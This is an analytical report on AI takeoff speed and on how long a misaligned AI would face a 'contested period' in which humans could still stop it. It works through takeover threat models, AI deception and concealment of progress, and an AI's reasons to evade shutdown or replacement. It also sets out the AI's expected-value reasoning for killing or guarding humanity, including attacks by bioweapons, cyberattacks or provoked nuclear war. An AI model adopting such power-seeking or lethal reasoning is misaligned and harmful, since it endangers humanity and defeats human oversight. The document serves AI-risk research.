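# Takeoff speed and how long humans remain a threat to a rising AI

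## The question, the terms and the basic argument

In writing on AI risk, *takeoff* is the transition from AI roughly as capable as humans to AI far more capable than all of humanity. *Takeoff speed* is how quickly this happens, measured, for example, by calendar time or the growth of the world economy. During takeoff, there may be a period when an AI whose goals conflict with human interests can do humanity great harm but humanity can still stop it. A slower takeoff plausibly makes this period longer. A longer period might also give the AI more reason to kill people, which would be a reason to doubt the common assumption that slower progress is safer.

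The worry starts from *misaligned AI*, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what its developers and people in general want. Developers train current systems against a measure of success rather than writing goals into them directly, and the systems pick up goals through a process that nobody can easily inspect. The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, describes two ways this can go wrong. The measure may not match what the developers had in mind, or the system may learn a goal that fits their intent during training but departs from it in new surroundings. Goldstein also gives a reason to expect conflict whatever an AI's goal is. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, autonomy and resources, so the AI has reason to gather them, leaving less for the people who hold them now. This tendency is usually called *instrumental convergence*.

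A *takeover* is the outcome in which misaligned AI gains effectively all power over the world, whether or not anyone dies. The definition in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, excludes power that AIs acquire by paying or trading with humans, so long as the AIs largely keep their side of the deals.

### The contested period

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other assets large enough "to achieve complete world domination". In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, the AI researcher Kaj Sotala (2018) added a lower threshold, the *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to put human society at risk of catastrophe. Sotala defines a catastrophe as serious damage to human well-being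 on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. He wanted a term for AIs that might act too early, kill hundreds of millions of people and still lose.

The two marks roughly bound the *contested period*, the time during which the AI can seriously harm humanity and humanity can still defeat or cripple the AI. The period ends when the AI reaches a decisive strategic advantage.

A dispute about 1945 illustrates how far apart the marks can lie. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one commenter suggested that the United States may have held a decisive advantage in the first year of the atomic bomb, if it had chosen to attack Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have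 crippled it. If the second commenter is right, the United States could have killed enormous numbers of people without being sure of winning. An AI in the contested period would be in much the same position, and it might be just as hard for anyone, including the AI, to tell whether it had passed the upper mark.

Neither mark is a fixed level of intelligence. Sotala points out that how good an AI must be at biological warfare before it poses a major risk depends on how good the world's defences are. Whoever controls a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. An AI could therefore enter the contested period with one or two dangerous skills and mediocre abilities elsewhere, perhaps before takeoff in the usual sense had begun. The contested period need not start or end at the same time as takeoff, because it depends on what the AI and humanity can do to each other,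 not just on what the AI can do.

### Where the takeoff debate came from

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, debated the future of AI on a blog. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventions building on one another over decades. Yudkowsky expected a few hours to a few years, because AI that was good at research would speed up its own improvement. He set out the case in a 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Much of the debate's later vocabulary comes from Bostrom's book. In Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a guide to the relevant chapter, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate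 takeoff likely. Grace did not think his argument held. She thought its most controversial step was the assumption that AI would either improve explosively or soon reach "crossover", the point after which its own work drives most of its further improvement. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for a more gradual takeoff in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. When the two debated in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that some inventions, such as the atomic bomb, have no slightly worse version that gives warning, and that a deceptive AI could hide how far it had come. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. The word "slow" causes a good deal of confusion, because Christiano's "slow" takeoff would mostly count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

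Both camps cared about takeoff speed largely because it affects how much warning people get. In a slow takeoff, people can see the change coming, test AIs that are slightly below human level and bring governments in, while in a fast one they have to rely on whatever safety methods already exist. On this view, more time is mostly good for humanity. According to the argument about the contested period, some of that time counts against humanity, because an AI that people can still stop has something to fear from them.

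### Taking power and killing people

A misaligned AI might have reasons to kill people besides fear of them. Redwood Research sorts the possible causes of death into three groups. Killing large numbers of people might help the AI seize or keep power. Industrial expansion might make the Earth unliveable, for instance by boiling the oceans. Or the AI's training might have left it with preferences about humans that killing them would satisfy.

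The *security motive*, which belongs to the first group, is to kill people because they might otherwise stop the AI or build a rival to it. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares gives both this reason and the industrial one. He argues that an AI indifferent to humanity would use up the biosphere and the sun's energy for its own projects, killing people as a by-product. He also argues that humans who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real problem for the first.

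The difference matters because an AI's slight concern for people could save most of them if it were already dominant, but do very little for them while the outcome was still in doubt. Redwood Research estimates that sparing people during an industrial expansion would likely delay it by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so an AI that cared about people even slightly might let them live. An AI that needed the deaths in order to win would probably not hold back unless human survival was among its main aims.

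Whether earlier writers fully recognised the security motive is disputed. Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, charges Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others with neglecting the possibility that an AI would come to see people as a threat and deliberately eliminate them. The charge is too sweeping in Bostrom's case. His takeover scenario, as Grace's *Superintelligence 8* summarises it, has the AI prepare in secret and then act openly, "perhaps killing the humans at the outset to remove opposition". Totschnig has a point about the setting, though, because Bostrom's AI is already in a strong position and chooses when to attack. Totschnig describes an AI and humanity that are each vulnerable to the other, which could lead to all-out war. This mutual vulnerability also defines the contested period.

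### The argument in five steps

The case for linking takeoff speed to killing runs as follows.

1. Between an AI too weak to threaten humanity and an AI that humanity cannot touch lies a range of relative power in which each side can hurt the other.
2. The faster an AI's power grows, the sooner it crosses that range.
3. Inside the range, killing people buys the AI security, because living people might stop it or build a rival.
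4. Beyond the range, killing people buys almost no security, because they can no longer do either.
5. So a slow takeoff keeps the security motive alive for longer than a fast one.

Goldstein's work gives the first step its best support. He deliberately limits his analysis to AIs that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. He excludes much weaker systems because they would pose little risk, and much stronger ones because strategic models of war "have no application to humans who step on ant-hills". The models stop applying, he argues, because the costs of conflict decrease as the disparity in power approaches its limit. They describe parties that must each consider what the other can do, as in the bargaining model, where two sides weigh a costly war against a deal, and a person stepping on an ant-hill doesn't have to consider the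 ants. The models still apply to what Goldstein calls a wide "middle" of the range of AI capabilities, in which a misaligned AI could mount cyberattacks, drone attacks or chemical and biological terrorism but would still face hard choices about how to deal with people.

He gives no measurement of how wide the middle is, but the rest of the argument depends on it being wide. If it were narrow, an AI would cross it quickly even in a slow takeoff, and speed would hardly matter.

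The ant-hill comparison also gives some support to step 4, though less than it might seem. Ants cannot hurt the walker, so he gains no safety by destroying the nest. But destroying it is no risk or trouble to him either, so any slight reason of another kind would be enough. Likewise, once conflict can no longer hurt the AI, the AI has no security motive for attacking people, but it has also lost one reason it might have had to hold back. Step 4 covers only the security motive, so people could survive the contested period and still be killed by the AI's industrial activity afterwards.

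Soares's worry about rivals raises another objection to step 4. An AI that human armies can't threaten might still be threatened by the next AI that humans build. By definition, though, an AI with a decisive strategic advantage can prevail against all opposition, including rival projects. The remaining question is whether killing people takes fewer resources than watching them closely enough that they never build anything dangerous. Soares thinks it does. Christiano, replying under Soares's post, thinks killing might be the easiest way for a weak AI to prevail but says the gain would be negligible for a very powerful one. The section on why an AI with a small lead has more reason to kill assesses this disagreement, along with steps 3 and 4.

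Step 2 follows from arithmetic alone only if the distance is the same at every speed, since a fixed distance takes less time to cover at a higher speed. But human defences might improve a great deal during a slow takeoff and push the upper mark further off, or AI might grow quickly in the laboratory and slowly in factories and armies. The next section discusses these possibilities.

Step 5 follows from the other four, but it is weaker than it sounds because it concerns only how long the AI has a reason to attack, not how strong that reason is at any moment or whether the AI ever acts on it. An AI might have grounds to attack for ten years and wait the whole time for better odds. Whether it would wait depends partly on *replacement risk*, the chance that its developers shut it down or retrain it, or that another AI overtakes it, before it can act. The section on striking and waiting discusses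 this.

Two further sections return to step 3. One covers how dangerous people would be to the AI, and in particular whether they would start a *preventive war*, a war that a declining party begins to avoid facing a stronger opponent later. The other covers whether the AI could get its security from a settlement. The main obstacle to a settlement is the *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later. The report then considers the overall effect on human survival, weighing the extra time for killing against the extra time for preventing a takeover.

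The argument assumes that someone builds a misaligned AI and that the AI seeks power at human expense. If no such AI appears, takeoff speed matters for other reasons. The argument also covers only one of several motives an AI might have for killing people, and perhaps not the deadliest. Redwood Research, in what it calls "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative subject, guesses that industrial expansion after a takeover would kill around 30% of people in expectation. It guesses that the struggle for power itself, including failed attempts, would kill around 25%, assuming industrial expansion does not cause extinction. The length of the contested period could change the second figure most directly. Redwood Research expects that figure to be higher if the AIs are less powerful, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning without killing more people.

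## How takeoff speed affects the length of the contested period

According to the second step of the argument, the faster an AI's power grows, the less time it spends in the range where it and humanity can each hurt the other. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI enters the contested period with a tenth of humanity's power and leaves it with a hundred times as much as humanity. Its relative power must grow a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings. At one doubling a month the period lasts about ten months, and at one a year it lasts about ten years.

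Nobody knows exactly how powerful the AI would be when the contested period begins or ends, but the period's length depends less on these thresholds than on how fast the AI's power grows. If the AI needed a thousand times humanity's power to be safe, instead of a hundred, its power would have to double about thirteen times during the period instead of about ten, making the period about a third longer. If its power doubled once a year instead of once a month, the period would last twelve times as long.

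The example also assumes that humanity stands still. In fact people would probably get stronger during takeoff, by building better defences and by using AIs that remained under their control. The length of the period then depends on the difference between two growth rates:

$T = \dfrac{\log_2(U/L)}{a-h}$

Here $T$ is the length of the period in years, and $L$ and $U$ are the levels of relative power at which it opens and closes. The AI's power doubles $a$ times per year, and humanity's doubles $h$ times. If the AI's power doubles every year, the period lasts ten years when humanity's power stays constant and twenty when it doubles every two years. If the AI's power doubles every month, the same human progress adds less than two weeks. If humanity's power doubles as often as the AI's, the period never ends.

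So human progress at a fixed pace widens the gap in the length of the contested period between slow and fast takeoffs, which supports step 2. It no longer does so if human defences speed up along with AI, for instance because people use each new generation of AI for defence. In that case, the contested period gets longer by the same proportion in slow and fast takeoffs.

Growth might also accelerate. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 80 per cent as long as the one before, ten doublings take about four and a half years. The AI matches humanity after a little over three doublings, so it is the weaker side for more than half of this period. If every doubling took the same time, it would be weaker for only a third of the period. Two periods of equal length can therefore be quite different, because a weak AI and a strong one have different reasons to attack.

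### Measures of takeoff speed

Nobody has a way to measure the relative power of humans and AI, so researchers measure things that are easier to define. The best-known measure is Christiano's test, which counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. The full definition, quoted by the research group AI Impacts, also requires output to double over eight years before it first doubles within two. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year. The world economy now grows by about 3 per cent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be extraordinary by historical standards.

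Suppose AI does the same kinds of work as people, and its output triples every year. Four years before AI output matches human output, it is only about 1 per cent as large. Over those four years total output almost doubles, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. In the following year AI output grows from one to three times human output, so total output grows from two to four times human output, which is the first doubling within a year. Tripling every year is therefore close to the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff. If people and AI produce more together than they would separately, output rises earlier and the takeoff counts as slower.

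World output is a flawed measure for the contested period because power can shift before output rises. Output rises some time after AI gains the skills to raise it, since companies have to adopt the technology and reorganise around it. The steam engine and the electric dynamo both required costly restructuring, and such a technology can even lower output at first. A takeover would also come some time after AI gained the skills for it, but those are different skills, and the delay might be much shorter because an AI seeking control has to neutralise its opponents but doesn't have to wait for companies to reorganise.

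European colonial expansion is some precedent for power shifting before output. By 1700 European empires ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, while world output was still growing about as slowly as it had for centuries. Rapid growth came only in the nineteenth century. This supports the claim that power shifts first, but not any claim about how fast it shifts, since the conquests took about two hundred years.

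However, AI products may have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies. If companies can deploy a new model within months, AI could raise output noticeably before anyone builds a version capable of taking over. This seems plausible for software, but less so for anything that involves construction or regulation. Either way, output doesn't closely track power, so the contested period could be short or long whether takeoff is slow or fast by Christiano's definition.

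In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson chose to measure takeoff speed by what AI can do rather than by economic growth. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable, that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority, and that there is enough computing power to run all the copies of the AI required. AI at the 20 per cent level could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output if organisations used it wherever it was profitable.

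Davidson estimated how long it would take to gain the extra *effective compute* needed to train the more capable AI. Effective compute is the quantity of computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. He guessed that the more capable AI would need about 10,000 times as much, though anything from 10 to 100 million times seemed plausible to him. Better algorithms, cheaper chips and higher spending all increase effective compute, and because their effects multiply, their growth rates add. With human investment alone, effective compute would grow about tenfold every two years, so a 10,000-fold increase would take eight years. When he assumed that AI would do part of the research, his best guess fell to five years. A simulation over many combinations of uncertain inputs gave a median of about three years.

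His personal median was also three years, with a 10 per cent chance of less than four months and a 10 per cent chance of more than twenty years. He expected the next stage, from AI that matches human professionals to AI that greatly surpasses them, to take less than a year. Algorithms were already doubling in efficiency about once a year, and human-level AI would multiply the research effort behind them more than tenfold.

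This measure is a better proxy for the contested period than output is. Davidson thought that AI able to do all cognitive work could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to. If he is right, AI would have a decisive strategic advantage by about the end of his three years. But he also said that his model leaves out the delay between developing an AI and deploying it, and that it can't be used to predict when a misaligned AI would be able to kill everyone. These omissions matter a lot if the AI must build things before it can win.

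Other researchers measure the speed of AI research itself, because a rapid takeoff would probably start there. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives a simple test for the case where AI does the research and the number of chips stays fixed. If doubling research effort makes the algorithms at least twice as good, each doubling of the number of digital researchers makes the next one possible. Progress speeds up if the improvement is above this twofold threshold and gradually slows if it is below. There is a good chance that the true value is above the threshold, though estimates from past research don't rule out a lower one. Even above it, other constraints, such as the fixed number of chips, eventually limit progress.

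### Software, industry and military strength

The ten-doublings example treats power as one number, but an AI might be far better than people at research while owning no factories. Two papers from Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, explain why the components of power could grow at different rates.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops in which AI could improve AI, by writing better software, designing better chips, or producing more chips. These loops have different delays. A better algorithm can go into use once someone has tested it and trained a model with it. A better chip design can't be used until a factory has made the chips, and producing more chips means building more factories.

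*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) extends the analysis to the whole physical economy by studying a loop in which robots build the factories that build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar call it a rough research note, but it has the most useful numbers for estimating how long an AI would have to rely on people.

They expect the industrial loop to start later than the software one because physical work is harder to automate. AI research covers a narrower range of tasks, all done on computers, and leaves plenty of records to learn from, whereas data about physical tasks is expensive to gather. They also expect the industrial loop to run more slowly. The computation that a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less, while they guess that the doubling time for robot technology is between one and four years. A company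 that trains a powerful AI can also run millions of copies immediately, whereas a company with a perfect design for a humanoid robot would need years to produce millions of them.

Industrial growth would begin with human workers. An AI could direct them through phones and sensors, suggest improvements as they worked and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, combining a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling as office workers moved into manual jobs. Further growth would then need robots that could do all the work, including making more robots. A last stage would use atomic-scale machines.

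The length of the contested period depends on how fast robots can multiply. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how much faster robots might double with today's physical technology and unlimited AI labour to control it. One of their methods uses American manufacturing, which each year adds value equal to about half the value of its buildings and equipment. At that rate, factories that produced only more factories would take about two years to double. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

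The other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A robot that worked day and night and matched the best human labourers might do $240,000 worth of work a year and cost $100,000, so it would pay for itself in five months. That estimate is too short, because a robot's current price covers only the use of existing factory space, and rapid growth would require building new factories very quickly. Correcting for this gives one to two years, though free AI labour in the factories might reduce that to about one year.

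The paper's main text estimates that the first doublings will each take on the order of a year, but its appendix concludes with "a few years". Later doublings should be faster, since costs fall as production rises. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles, and they think doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or days.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how long the expansion would take. People had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when the paper appeared, and ten doublings would bring the total to about 100 million. Suppose that is enough to run an AI's industry without human workers, and that the first doubling takes a year. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the whole expansion takes about five and a half years. It takes two years if the rate doubles after every doubling, and seven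 and a half if the rate doubles only after every five. If the first doubling took two years instead, all of these times would double. Converting car factories to make robots would speed up the early stages, and an AI might need far fewer than 100 million robots, or different machines.

It is unclear how likely any of this is. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later podcast, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for self-sustaining growth is stronger for physical industry than for software. They also discuss doubling times as short as a week and the limits that natural resources might set. The physicist Damon Binder discusses his analysis of the same question in Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). A reader who reposted that interview thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how probable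 it was.

Military strength could follow either pattern. An AI that fights by breaking into computer networks grows stronger as fast as its software improves, but one that needs new drones has to wait for factories to build them. An AI might also seize existing weapons, or set their owners against each other, without building anything. But those weapons protect people too, because an army could use them to destroy a new power station or robot factory, which is large and fixed in place. An AI could therefore be dangerous well before it could defend an industrial base of its own.

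### The physical limit

Suppose an AI can't survive an open conflict until it has its own power supply, chip factories and robots, and building them takes three years however fast it thinks. If it starts building when the contested period begins, the period must last at least three years. A period that would otherwise have lasted ten months now lasts three years, but one that would have lasted ten years stays the same length, because the AI can build while it does everything else.

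The following table compares the three versions of the example. The last column ignores growth in humanity's power.

| AI's power doubles every | Humanity stands still | Humanity's power doubles every two years | AI needs three years to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| month | 10 months | about 10½ months | 3 years |
| three months | 2½ years | almost 3 years | 3 years |
| year | 10 years | 20 years | 10 years |

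With the physical limit, a twelvefold difference in takeoff speed produces only about a threefold difference in the length of the contested period. Below three years, faster thinking doesn't shorten the period further unless it also speeds up construction. It probably would to some extent, since a clever AI could design simpler factories and waste less time. Davidson and Hadshar treat the speed of industrial growth as a risk factor because many routes to takeover require new physical infrastructure, so faster growth would allow an earlier takeover.

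The limit weakens in two situations. The first is when people have already done much of the building for their own reasons. During a slow takeoff, companies might spend ten years building huge numbers of robots and automated power stations before any AI became dangerous. The AI would then only need to take control of them. In a sudden takeoff, it would have to start with the very few robots that exist today. So a slow takeoff could end with a short physical phase, while a fast one could leave an AI dependent on people for years. This is the opposite of what one would expect from step 2.

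In the other, the AI keeps human workers. It needs working power stations, but either robots or frightened people could run them. An AI that had disarmed every government could direct human labour in the way Davidson and Hadshar describe for the first stage of industrial growth. The contested period would be over because nobody could defeat the AI. But the AI would still stop working if everyone died, so it would have a strong reason to keep at least some people alive. The discussion of settlements takes up how much bargaining power people would get from being needed.

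### What opens and closes the period

The contested period begins when the AI can do serious harm. Sotala's point about biological warfare implies that better vaccines or more secure computer systems would delay that moment. A faster takeoff brings it forward and leaves less time to develop such defences, so the period can start earlier as well as end earlier.

When the contested period ends depends on what the AI still needs from people and on how well people can act together. An AI needs electricity, cooling, working chips and someone to replace broken parts. As long as people provide these, they can in principle take them away. But if copies of the AI run in twenty countries, switching off the computers in nineteen of them may not be enough. Every government would have to recognise the danger and accept losing services that its hospitals and banks might by then rely on. A government that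 thought its own copy was loyal might refuse.

Humanity's usable power may therefore be much less than its total power. In the example, an AI with a hundredth of humanity's total power might be a match for the people willing and able to oppose it. Division among people would make the contested period both start and end earlier, so it might be no shorter. It would be shorter if people began united and became divided partway through.

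Takeoff speed matters because governments take time to respond. Suppose they need six months to notice that something is wrong, agree on a response and carry it out. To succeed, they must start within the first four months of a ten-month contested period, but could start at any time in the first nine and a half years of a ten-year one. The second period is twelve times as long, but it gives them more than twenty-eight times as long to start. If governments need ten months to respond, a ten-month period leaves them no time to delay, even though humanity is strong enough to win for most of it.

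This supports step 2 and also changes its meaning. An AI has reason to fear people who could stop it in practice, so one that knew governments were slow would feel secure earlier than a comparison of resources suggests. It might also overestimate how slow they are. It would then fear people less than it should, and they would have a better chance of stopping it.

### The evidence on speed in late 2026

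METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether AI is already speeding up its own development. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its evaluators interviewed about fifteen staff and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use.

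METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

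Adding models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. METR also guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

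The ratio measures how much faster the index rises. It can't be read as a change in the balance of power, because nobody has shown how many index points correspond to a doubling of power. If power rose exactly in step with the index, a 1.9-fold increase in speed would shorten a ten-year contested period to a little over five years, and the range of 1.1 to 2.9 would give anything from nine years to three and a half. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to more complicated real-world work.

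*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found a clear acceleration in several measures of capability, starting around when reasoning models arrived in 2024. It has a similar limitation, because the measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI cautions that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

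Any such index has a more basic problem as a measure of the contest between AI and humanity. A more capable model adds to humanity's power if it does what people want and to the AI's power if it doesn't, but its score is the same either way. METR judged the danger separately in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, but still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

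In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved. A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

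The two statements conflict less than they seem to. AI can do a lot of useful work on a new model without making the whole process much faster, if people still have to make the slow decisions or wait for experiments to finish. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing progress made since the October assessment. But he made the remark in an interview and gave no figure to compare with METR's.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tried to separate the stages. It tracked inputs, such as how much OpenAI's staff used coding agents; the research process itself; and outputs, such as experiments, lines of code and scores on OpenAI's own capabilities index. The distinction is useful because the early stages can speed up a lot while the last one barely changes. A laboratory could write ten times as much code and get only slightly better models. Similarly, models could get much better while an AI's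 ability to survive without people hardly changed.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. If that continues, people will know less about how fast a takeoff is moving when they most need to know.

### What the newer forecasts imply

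METR's finding led several forecasters to expect a faster takeoff. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. She notes that progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithms have sped up, algorithms must now be improving three times as fast to double the total. She uses a range of two to three times.

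Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing power grows no faster than before, making algorithmic progress two to three times faster requires roughly four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. If each improvement in AI speeds up the research behind the next one, the simplest extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

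The calculation shows why a modest-looking ratio could matter so much, but the extrapolation is much less certain than the arithmetic. It assumes the acceleration will compound, and it starts from a measured increase that could be anywhere from slight to nearly threefold. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That gives Cotra some support, though Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

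In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes another forecast, by Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data on how much of its research AI does. If that trend continues, Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027, and research there could be close to fully automated by the end of the year. Mowshowitz adds that recent progress could look like a single jump to anyone who considers only public models, but that including the unreleased models shows a steady acceleration.

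All these forecasts concern software. If they are right, and if Davidson and Hadshar are also right that the first robot doublings would take about a year each, AI could go from matching the best researchers to far surpassing them in months, then spend several years building the industry it would need to operate without people. This would be a very fast takeoff by Davidson's original measure, yet the contested period could still last for years. For most of that time, the AI would be much cleverer than its human opponents but would still depend on them to run its power stations.

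## Why an AI with a small lead has more reason to kill

If an AI can outthink people but still depends on them to run its power stations, the people who threaten it are also its workforce. Step 3 of the argument says that killing people would make such an AI safer. Step 4 says that this stops being true once the AI is far enough ahead. Much of the older writing on AI risk had little reason to separate the two cases. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that classic analyses rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. If that assumption is false, an AI faces much more complex trade-offs.

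### How killing could help a weak AI

In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argues that a very powerful AI would gain almost nothing by killing people. He says even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one in a billion chance of being seriously inconvenienced by humanity. For comparison, he puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year.

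Killing might still be the easiest way for a weak AI to win. Christiano gives two examples. The AI might threaten mass killing to make people back down, and carry out the threat if they refused. Or it might find no reliable way to make people harmless except to kill them. Both examples depend on the AI being weak, because an AI that could disarm armies and watch every laboratory wouldn't need to threaten cities or kill scientists.

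Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's 2025 notes on deaths from AI takeover, also suggests that a weaker AI has more reason to kill. He adds that an AI might hold most of the world's power and still be slightly threatened by the people it had beaten. Killing most of them could then improve its odds of staying in charge, by a little or a lot.

An attack could be useful to the AI even if it fell far short of causing extinction. *Extinction Attacks* describes one that leaves humanity badly weakened but still slightly stronger than the AI. If the AI then grows faster than people can rebuild, it overtakes them and keeps pulling ahead. The essay suggests that an AI might do this kind of damage by manipulating states into a nuclear war.

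This suggests that takeoff speed affects how strong the security motive is, as well as how long it lasts. Suppose an attack halves humanity's power. This doubles the AI's relative power, so it saves the AI the time it would have needed to double its own power, during which people might have stopped it. That saves a month if the AI's power doubles every month, but a year if it doubles every year. A successful attack is therefore worth more to the AI in a slow takeoff, although an AI might still prefer to wait, for reasons covered in the next section.

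Human coups are some evidence against Christiano's claim about weak AIs. Plotters are usually much weaker than the society they want to control, yet coups often kill few people. The plotters capture a few key offices and convince everyone else that resistance is pointless, whereas a massacre might unite the country against them. An AI with a small lead might do the same. But coup leaders usually want a population to govern and need soldiers and officials after the coup, while an AI needs people only until machines can replace them.

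### How much killing is worth to the AI

Let $p$ be the AI's chance of losing if it spares people and $q$ its chance of losing if it kills them. Killing people increases its security by $p-q$, as a share of everything at stake. If killing cuts the chance of losing from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, the AI gains six percentage points, which is enormous for an AI that hopes to control every resource it can ever reach. If its chance of losing is already one in a billion when it spares people, it can gain at most one part in a billion by killing them.

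Suppose the AI cares a little about people and values their survival at a millionth of everything it stands to win. If killing them makes it six percentage points more secure, that gain is worth 60,000 times as much to it as their survival, so it kills them. With a larger lead, it might gain only one part in a billion by killing them. Their survival is then worth a thousand times as much to it as the gain, so it lets them live, even though its values haven't changed.

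The weak point in this comparison is the figure of one in a billion. An AI could be very powerful and still be unable to rule out a hidden weapon or a flaw in its own plans. If it thought there was one chance in 100,000 that it had badly misjudged the danger, and that killing people would remove this danger too, the possible gain would be ten times as large as its concern for people. So step 4 requires the AI to be confident of its safety as well as powerful. Christiano would presumably reply that a powerful AI can become confident by using slightly more of its resources for protection.

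### Guarding people instead

Soares doubts that protection would take fewer resources than killing, because surviving people might build a rival superintelligence. He says killing people sounds much easier than building a monitoring system that could catch every such attempt while people, whom he calls "clever antagonists", were trying to subvert it.

Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, replied in the same discussion that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every living person using far less than a trillionth of its resources. The guards would use little energy compared with what people's own bodies use, and they could also run people's housing and local machinery. This would require no new inventions, since the AI's society would already have equally secure systems everywhere else.

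How much of a burden it would be to guard everyone depends on how much the AI owns. A human body uses about 100 watts, so guards that used as much power as the eight billion people they watched would need about 800 gigawatts. That is about two quadrillionths of the sun's output, which an AI with industry in space could easily supply. But it is also more than a fifth of all the electricity the world now generates. An AI that still relied on today's power stations would find that a heavy burden, and it would have to put sensors or robots near billions of people who could smash them. Shulman's estimate supports step 4, but it also supports step 3, because a weak AI lacks the resources for the guarding that makes killing unnecessary for a strong one.

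It might be easier to guard computers than people. One commenter under Soares's post argued that an AI could take all the advanced chips, and that it would kill people solely for fear of a rival in only a narrow range of situations. But to take the chips, an AI would have to enter data centres in several nuclear-armed states without those states' consent, and an AI that could do so would have more or less won already. Another commenter suggested destroying all human technology, because eight billion people without technology couldn't build a superintelligence any time soon. As the commenter admitted, most people depend on global supply chains to survive, so this might be almost as deadly as a direct attack.

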